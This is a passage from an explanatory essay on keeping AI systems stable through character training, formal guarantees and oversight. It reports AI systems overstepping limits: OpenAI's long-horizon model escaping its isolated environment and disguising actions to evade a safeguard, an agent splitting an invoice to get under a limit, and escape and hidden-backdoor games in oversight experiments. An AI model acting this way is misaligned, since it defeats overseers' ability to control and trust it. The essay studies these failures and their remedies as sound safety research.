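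Several experiments provide evidence for the account. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued by naming paperclip-making as the goal. That goal is common in stories about dangerous AI, and it's hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it. Researchers have also found features inside models that are active when the model reads about sycophantic or secretive people, and amplifying these features produces the same traits in the Assistant.

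How much safety this provides depends on whether anything besides the character drives the system's behavior. At one extreme, the underlying network is a neutral simulator, and only the character has goals. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the character only as long as doing so serves those goals. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, where post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a company that trained for user engagement could end up with a system that picks whichever character keeps the user talking, even if none of the characters has that aim.

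One experiment is evidence against the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user flips a coin, with heads meaning a probability puzzle and tails a script for poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained version showed no such preference. So the Assistant's likes and dislikes affected text the model wrote as the user.

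Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They did not find that it became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think much larger amounts of post-training could produce goals that belong to no character. They also name settings where the account might fail, such as work with genomic data or direct control of hundreds of factories. Human writing contains few examples of good conduct in such settings. The account is therefore more reassuring about situations where a decent person's behaviour is easy to imagine than about those that are strange to people as well. Even in familiar settings, research from the MATS fellowship suggests that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default character.

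### How much contrary training a character survives

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes character training as largely unexplored in public literature as of mid-2026. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough independent test so far in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a small world so they could control everything a model had learned about it.

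In this world, an AI dispatcher decides which trading crew to send on each voyage. It can follow either of two motives. One is to pick the cheapest crew. The other is to obey the Charter, a code of seven clauses loosely based on egalitarian principles. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers midtrained models on documents about dispatchers who follow one of the motives, mixed half and half with ordinary pretraining text.
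2. They gave the models basic training in following instructions.
3. They fine-tuned them on 8,192 worked examples. In the ambiguous version, the cheapest crew was always also the crew that the Charter required, so every example fitted both motives.
4. They tested the models on cases where the two motives called for different crews.

They used two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion, and they varied midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The main results are for GLM-4.5-Air after 190 million tokens of midtraining:

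| Motive taught in midtraining | Later worked examples | Choices that followed the midtrained motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% favour the Charter | 46% |

The ambiguous rows support the design view. When later training left the motive open, midtraining determined it, as Li and colleagues had found. But 164 contrary examples, totaling at most about 80,000 tokens, were enough to override the effect of 190 million tokens of documents.

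The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they couldn't teach the model which one to follow. All the examples that could teach this favored the same motive. In the CoinRun experiments, a similar share of varied levels greatly reduced the problem, so a few examples that distinguish between two motives can evidently make a design succeed or fail.

Interviewing the models about their values would also hardly have revealed the damage. The model that had switched to the cheapest crew could still recite the Charter, and in conversation it endorsed the Charter about as often as the model that followed it. The two differed in how they responded to cost. After purely ambiguous examples, the model kept to the Charter even as the Charter's crew became more expensive, whereas after the 2% it departed from the Charter more and more as the price rose.

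A second experiment bears more directly on unfamiliar conditions. Every worked example followed the Charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, with or without midtraining on the Charter. On the other two, midtraining raised obedience from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This is a serious weakness, because developers can't demonstrate the right action for a situation they haven't anticipated.

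The effect also depended on the form of later training. With a newer Gemma model, midtraining raised Charter-following by 34% when the ambiguous examples came as worked answers, but by only 8% when the model learned the same task through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. In a separate setting, an invented programming language called Python 4, models followed the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on.

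The tasks were simple, most conditions had only one training run, and Baines and colleagues expect that the leading companies have better methods. Their results also contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to. In Anthropic's test of persistence, the later reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Character appears to survive later training that agrees with it, but not training that contradicts it.

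Commercially, the important case is heavy training on difficult tasks, where cutting corners sometimes earns a reward. There is little evidence on whether stability survives such training, and it is not encouraging. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues (2026), in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear as models trained to reason. Anthropic states in *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it didn't test whether its gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Frontier models still misbehave. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

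### The test that nobody can safely run

More testing would settle much of this, but not the most important case. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers situations in which an AI could escape human control and people rely on it not to. They could only test whether it would refuse by giving it the chance to escape, and if it did escape, they couldn't correct the mistake and try again. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

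He doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had it. Engineers also got the moon landing right on the first attempt. And an AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, which is much easier than behaving well in all possible ones. But making an AI more capable makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer safe ways to test it. An AI that is good enough at hacking, for example, is dangerous on almost any ordinary computer.

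His answer has four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions wherever people can safely test it, and make sure they can judge accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure it isn't behaving well merely to mislead people about what it will do later.
3. Learn enough about how conduct carries over between conditions to predict the move from safe situations to dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out attempts to escape control.

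Carlsmith expects the fourth step to be comparatively easy, since most sensible instructions already forbid sabotage and seizing power. He considers the second the hardest, because an AI with bad intentions would try to look exactly like one with good intentions. For the third, he relies on developers' ability to experiment on AI systems in ways that nobody can on people. They can run a model through a huge number of situations, change its training slightly, run it again, and compare what happened inside it. He admits that all this barely amounts to a plan.

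The dispatcher experiment shows why the third step would be hard even if the second were solved. Nothing suggests that those models were trying to fool anyone, yet talking with them did not reveal how they would choose a crew.

Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the range of safe motivations is at least wider than pessimists suppose. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a powerful AI whose values are even slightly wrong will produce a worthless world, because it will pursue those values to an extreme. Carlsmith largely accepts this for an AI that tries to bring about some long-term outcome. He would prefer an AI that checks whether each available action follows its instructions and refuses to take any that don't. His model is a person who refuses to lie now even if that means telling five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise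 the number of lies in the world.

An AI that is averse to forbidden actions can have quite strange motives and still be safe, provided the aversion outweighs whatever it would gain from those actions. Restricting what the AI can do helps, because it then has less to gain from forbidden actions.

The main problem, as Carlsmith concedes, is that companies also want AI systems that pursue distant goals tenaciously, and having a goal gives a system a reason to get around any constraint on reaching it. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles may treat a rule as another obstacle, as the payments agent did when it split the invoice. Carlsmith's design needs an aversion that holds however much is at stake. The dispatcher that dropped the Charter as the price rose had lost that kind of aversion after 164 examples. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives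 to restrain systems smarter than people, and that anyone forced to do so should quickly move on to something better.

### What a proof covers

A proof would replace the prediction about character with something firmer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the most ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain about it.
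- A specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes. The proof may put a limit on the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

A powerful AI can propose a plan or a small control program together with a proof, and a much simpler program can check the proof before anything runs. The checker doesn't have to analyze a huge neural network, and it rejects a wrong proof however capable the AI is. If the scheme works, greater capability helps, because a better AI finds more plans that pass.

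The payments company's transfer-limit program is a small example of this idea. But when the agent splits a payment in half, both halves pass, because the specification covered single transfers and the company cared about totals. If the new banking tool also reports sums in a different currency, the program still compares two numbers correctly, but its world model assumes the old currency. In both cases, the company loses money even though the proof remains valid.

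In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to apply it to bounded systems such as energy and telecommunications networks, for which engineers already have good mathematical models. An office and the people an agent deals with are much harder to model. The framework is strongest where conditions are already well understood, so it doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar conditions. However, it requires people to state their assumptions about conditions, and a system that monitors those assumptions can stop when one fails.

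Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every claim of general ability or robustness is relative in a similar way. He measures the performance of an agent *A* with resources *B* as an average over a distribution of tasks μ:

*G*<sub>μ</sub>(*A*; *B*) = *E*<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ, *A*; *B*)]

Here Π is the agent's score on a task τ. Without μ the formula has no value, so nobody can check the claim "this system is general". He also argues that arbitrarily small changes in μ can destroy the property by introducing "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which the agent fails badly.

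The first point is right and useful. The second is less alarming than it sounds. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average by at most 0.01, so a change that small can overturn a verdict only if the system was already close to the pass mark. But averages hide rare disasters, and for safety the one task in a hundred that ruins the company matters more than the other 99. Cliff sets are therefore a good reason to distrust an average, though they don't make every guarantee fragile.

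Not all guarantees are relative to a distribution. The transfer limit holds for any mix of requests because the proof covers every request, however common it is. The limit is relative only to the world model. Majumdar also claims that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence in every case. This is the same kind of claim as the undecidability of the halting problem and has the same limits.

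### Designs with a reason to generalise

Some researchers look for properties that a system must have to cope with change at all. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They showed that if an agent's score stays close to the best possible across a wide enough range of distribution shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever its score depends on. A causal model represents what affects what, and how strongly, so it can predict the result of changing something, which a model of correlations can't do reliably. The closer the agent's score is to the best possible, the more accurate its causal model must be, and an agent that always achieves the best possible score must have learned the model exactly.

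The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. For example, a payments agent might be asked whether to pay or hold a certain type of invoice as the share of fraudulent ones gradually rises. At some share, a well-adapted agent switches from paying to holding. The two options are equally good on average at that point, which fixes the relation between the probabilities and costs involved. Enough switching points, under enough different shifts, determine the causal model. The main theorems assume that the agent is told which shift has occurred, and that its decision affects its score without changing the surroundings that the score depends on. The second assumption is a poor fit for agents that act over many steps.

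This result gives designers a reason to want causal understanding, since an agent without it will fail under some shift. But causal understanding provides only competence. Regret is measured against a score, and the theorem holds for any score that meets its conditions. An agent that embezzles reliably under changing conditions needs a good causal model of the company just as much as an honest agent does.

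If competence needs understanding and misconduct comes from goals, one response is to build a system that has understanding but no goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain observations and assigns each a probability, and another that answers questions by weighing all the theories. It would not pursue goals or act in the world. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

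The design is meant to work in unfamiliar conditions by recognizing its own uncertainty. When evidence is scarce, several theories fit it but make different predictions, so the system should report that it is unsure. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues worked out how a guardrail could use this uncertainty to judge an action by whichever plausible theory predicts the most harm.

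A guardrail this cautious will block most often in new situations, including many harmless ones. A deeper problem is that no computer can weigh every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and the approximation could go wrong far from its training data. The network could then make a confident prediction where the exact calculation would have given an uncertain one. Anyone can also turn a good predictor into something like an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report on a working Scientist AI.

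Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, leave the architecture open and change what developers train and test for. Ordinary learning theory asks whether success on sampled examples extends to new examples of the same task. They ask whether success on sampled *requirements* extends to new requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly a system does, a distribution *D* of situations, and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. For the payments agent, one might be "send the right sum, on foreign invoices, with an error rate below 1%". The goal is a system *h* that makes this probability as small as possible:

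*P*<sub>(ℓ, *D*, τ)∼*T*</sub>( *E*<sub>*x*∼*D*</sub>[ℓ(*h*, *x*)] > τ )

This is the chance that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from *T*, the whole population of requirements. Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Its overall imitation can improve because it follows wide, empty roads more exactly, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If each requirement has its own threshold, more exact imitation on easy roads can't make up for failing the hazard requirement.

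Their first theorem concerns checking a finished system. It estimates how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on those it trained for, using the squared amount by which it exceeds each threshold. To get within ε of the true gap with probability 1 − δ, an evaluator needs

*N* = ⌈8 log(4/δ)/ε²⌉

fresh requirements, with ⌈1/ε⌉ examples for each, plus as many examples again for the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. The guarantee holds for any system, however large and opaque, which is its great attraction.

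But an error of 0.1 is too large to rule out a system that violates every requirement. One that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of only 0.09. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements. A second method in the paper needs fewer examples, but somebody still has to supply the requirements.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator draws requirements independently from *T*, that all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and that nobody alters the system after seeing the results. The examples must also resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test. Most importantly, *T* must represent what people actually want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing faithful requirements remains an open problem. For example, a payments company's agent could meet every one of thousands of drawn requirements about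 sums, accounts and formats. If nothing in *T* covered splitting a payment to get under a limit, the agent could still do that with the next invoice.

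## The view that stability comes from oversight and correction

On the oversight view, an AI system stays stable mostly because people and other systems watch what it does, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. Suppose the payments agent splits that invoice to get under its limit, and the next morning a bookkeeper notices two payments where there should be one. She can ask a manager whether the full sum was acceptable, forbid split payments and search the records for earlier ones. She can do all this even if nobody foresaw that the agent might split a payment.

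The best argument for this view is that whoever writes a system's specification, training examples or requirements has to predict the conditions it will face, while an overseer sees the conditions that actually occur. For example, even if a limit on transfers has been proven to hold, somebody still has to notice if the bank starts reporting sums in another currency.

Some results that look bad for designers should encourage overseers. If 164 contrary examples could change the dispatcher's motive, a few well-chosen examples might also repair a bad one. The hard part is knowing which examples to add. In CoinRun, for instance, the easiest way to learn that the coin's position matters is to watch the agent run past the coin.

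### When correction works

Oversight keeps a system stable only if someone notices the failure, understands it well enough to choose a remedy, and applies it before the harm becomes irreversible. The bookkeeper may never notice the split payment, because each half looks ordinary. If she notices it but blames a fault at the bank, she will fix the wrong thing. And if the money went to a fraudster, he may have emptied the account by the time she starts work.

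Stopping a system takes less understanding than repairing it. The bookkeeper can cut off the agent's bank access without knowing why it split the payment, but she then has no good way to tell when to restore it.

Oversight and correction become harder as an AI system grows more capable, because fewer people can check its work, it works faster, and its actions reach further. Overseers can also become more capable if they have AI systems of their own, so much depends on whether they gain more than the system they oversee.

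### How many responses an overseer needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, worked out in the 1950s how varied a regulator's responses have to be. Imagine that the payments agent can run into, or cause, 1,000 kinds of disturbance, and that its supervisor has 10 distinct responses, such as approving a payment, holding it or asking the supplier for proof. However well she chooses, at least one response has to serve for 100 or more kinds of disturbance. If the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, at least 100 outcomes remain possible. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety:

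number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The supervisor would need 1,000 responses to guarantee the single outcome she wants. She would also have to tell the disturbances apart to match each one with the right response.

A more capable system can usually do more kinds of things. If a new agent raises the number of disturbances to 10,000 and the supervisor still has 10 responses, she cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 1,000. She would need 100 responses to bring that minimum back to its earlier level of 100.

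A weaker overseer may still succeed. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different outcomes, and a working off switch breaks that assumption. If the company cuts the agent's access to the bank, no more money moves, whichever of the 1,000 disturbances occurred. The company can also reduce the number of disturbances by letting the agent pay only registered suppliers. Both measures make the agent less useful, and the first fails if the agent can find another route to the bank. Many of the remaining outcomes may also be harmless, in which case nobody needs to tell them apart.

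The law is only an illustration here. Nobody has listed the kinds of trouble a real AI agent can cause, so nobody can apply the law with real numbers.

### Why delay matters

Ashby's count leaves out time. A simple rule shows how a sensible correction can make things worse if it comes late:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the error at step *t*, say how far the agent's weekly spending is above or below its target. The manager corrects a fraction *k* of the error each week, but her figures are *d* weeks old. Suppose that spending was on target until an error of 1 appeared, and that *k* is 0.5:

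| Delay *d* | Successive peaks of the error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, then half as much each week | It settles |
| 1 | 1, −0.25, 0.06 | It overshoots slightly and settles |
| 2 | 1, −0.75, 0.56 | It swings back and forth and settles |
| 3 | 1, −1.25, 1.5, −1.78 | It swings further each time |

With a delay of three weeks, spending is back on target in week five, but the manager is still looking at the figures for week two, so she keeps cutting. Spending falls well below target, and she then overcorrects in the other direction. For a positive *k*, the error settles only if *k* is less than 2cos(π*d*/(2*d* + 1)), which is about 0.445 when *d* is 3. A gentler correction, with *k* at 0.4, would work, but the error would disappear slowly.

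This example shows that an overseer can't always make up for late information by correcting harder. It isn't a model of AI oversight either, because an AI system's conduct can't be described by one number, and an overseer who stops the system altogether doesn't cause these swings.

Oversight can be slow in practice. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, which estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, scores rise about as much in 11 weeks as they used to in 21, so a review that takes as long as it did before is now further out of date when it appears.

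### How weaker overseers might supervise stronger systems

If overseers need more responses, finer distinctions and more speed, the obvious source is AI. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers the main ones:

- In iterated amplification, the overseer breaks a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers, which then serve to train the system.
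- In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. The hope is that it ends up better than its teacher.
- In consultancy, one model argues for its answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it.
- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge.

Suppose the payments agent wants to send money to a supplier's new account. A bookkeeper may not be able to investigate the supplier's whole history, but a second model, looking for reasons to refuse, might point to one email in which the account number changed. She then only has to check that email. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that developers can also reward whichever model wins the debate, so that debate trains models as well as checking them.

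*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a theorem behind this idea by Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and it is thought to include many problems whose answers the judge could never check alone. But real models don't play perfectly, and bad arguments can persuade real judges. AI overseers may also share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

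### Four oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent it. They paired many models with one another and gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard has rating *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini has rating *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

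*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

so a player who is 400 points behind should win about one game in 11. For general ability, the researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and finally level off once more ability no longer helps. Programs that the models wrote to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

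They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Overseer's success rate | Who gains from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | 13.5% | Both, but villagers more |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, against a model arguing the opposite | 51.7% | The judge |
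| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a working program | 10.0% | Both, but the Houdini more |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a narrated story | 9.4% | The monitor |

At a gap of 400 points, oversight failed about nine times in ten in three of the games and was hardly better than guessing in the fourth, debate. The success rate for debate is much higher than the others because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while an overseer in the other games would almost never win by chance. Success rates fall further as the gap widens.

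The last column is more encouraging because in three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the Houdini. The exception was code, which is the work that AI agents do most. In that game, more capable Houdinis succeeded more often because more of the functions they wrote worked, not because they were better at disguising harmful ones.

Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of overseers, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

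Whether such a chain helps depends on whether overseeing is easier than escaping. Suppose that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, that both ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 1,200 points ahead of the first overseer. If the first overseer supervises the final system directly, the researchers' formula gives it a 3% chance of success. With six steps of 200 points, each step has a 91% chance of success, and all six have a 56% chance of succeeding. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, dividing the gap into smaller steps lowers the overall chance of success.

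A 56% chance is much better than 3%, but still far below what anyone would accept in an aircraft. If each new generation of systems needs a new round of oversight and any failure is permanent, a 90% success rate per round gives only about a 48% chance of getting through seven rounds.

These figures shouldn't be taken as odds for real AI systems. The Houdinis were prompted to play a part, and telling a story about an escape is very different from carrying one out. The hidden functions were often obvious to people. Chatbot Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer, which is only a rough measure of ability. But the study does provide a method for finding out which kinds of oversight favour the overseer, and developers could apply it to more realistic tasks.

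### When debate helps a weaker judge

Later work helps explain why debate sometimes fails. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In consultancy, the model defended its solution to a weaker judge. In debate, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution and why. The researchers knew which solutions were correct, so they could score the judge.

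In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, the judge did better with a critic, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because a judge that approves a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed work earns a reward.

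In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling what was correct, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after the critic objected. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it.

Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. Their tasks also had answers that a program can check, and oversight is most needed where no such check exists. Still, a company could test both conditions before relying on an AI critic.

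### What happened with OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a full cycle of failure and correction involving a long-horizon model. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored its use. The model then behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

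In one case, the model had found a better way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to post them publicly. Its isolated environment should have prevented this, but the model got past the restriction after about an hour of trying. Earlier models had given up at that point.

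In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions so that the safeguard would not detect them. It stated this purpose openly, both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, which made it useful. But the model also kept going where its predecessors had stopped, and so reached situations that tests built for them did not cover. Safeguards that judged one action at a time were also poorly suited to a persistent model because, as with the split invoice, each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

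OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as tasks went on. OpenAI says the model then stayed aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
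- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

To check the new safeguards, the company re-ran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks since.

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. A developer releases a model to a few users under close watch, learns from what goes wrong, and widens access only after fixing the problems. The company mainly argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause. The case supports this argument, because real use exposed problems the tests had missed, and the company acted while few people were using the model.

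It is much harder to tell how well the correction worked, because OpenAI gives almost no figures. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misconduct, but the company doesn't say how much was caught before or after they were introduced. It also doesn't report how many sessions it examined, how often the model misbehaved in ordinary use, how long the pause lasted or how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Users who see too many false alarms will start dismissing them. The re-runs also couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

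OpenAI rated everything the new safeguards missed as low severity. In one of these cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so although it may be fair to call the result minor, that was partly due to luck.

The public posting also shows how quickly an action can become irreversible. OpenAI soon took the post down, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The information was harmless, but if it had been customer data or dangerous software, the company could not have taken it back.

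Zvi Mowshowitz, author of the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened, but he thinks the company didn't address the underlying problem. He thinks the model broke out of its environment because it prioritized finishing the task over the limits on how to do it, which better monitoring doesn't change. He doubts that a forgotten instruction was the cause. He argues that iterative deployment can work if each failure leads developers to the underlying problem, but that patching one failure after another leads to trouble later. He also points out that the old safeguards caught the misconduct only afterwards, and that OpenAI doesn't explain how the new ones will catch behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

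The criticism seems mostly right, although the training did more than treat symptoms if it kept the model aligned for longer. The new tests and the re-runs both came from known failures, so good results on them are weak evidence about unfamiliar failures. OpenAI was also lucky that the model was so open about what it was doing. Carlsmith's worry about generalisation without room for mistakes applies to systems that would not be so open, and to failures that no one can undo.

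### Assessors inside the laboratories

OpenAI investigated its own model and decided what to count and what to publish. Outsiders with enough access could check such an account and perhaps supply the missing figures. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give them "employee-like access".

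Anthropic was the first to begin, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

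On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task, which Mowshowitz's newsletter sets out in a later issue:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It may set its own priorities within that run.
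- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' unedited chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for further access. It pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce.

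Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The second restriction is a serious limitation, because the long-horizon model was an internal model when it misbehaved. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

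Apollo has somewhat different terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx says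 employees help outsiders find what they have missed, and such a rule is likely to discourage the employees who have the most to report.

Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself describes METR's task as narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, which Anthropic also says. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

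Wide access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the results, either. For example, METR investigated how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, separately from the embedded programme. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

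Assessors also face the problem that Ashby's law describes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation investigated, spending six days on site in all. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered those agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said that good ways of overseeing many AI agents working together don't yet exist.

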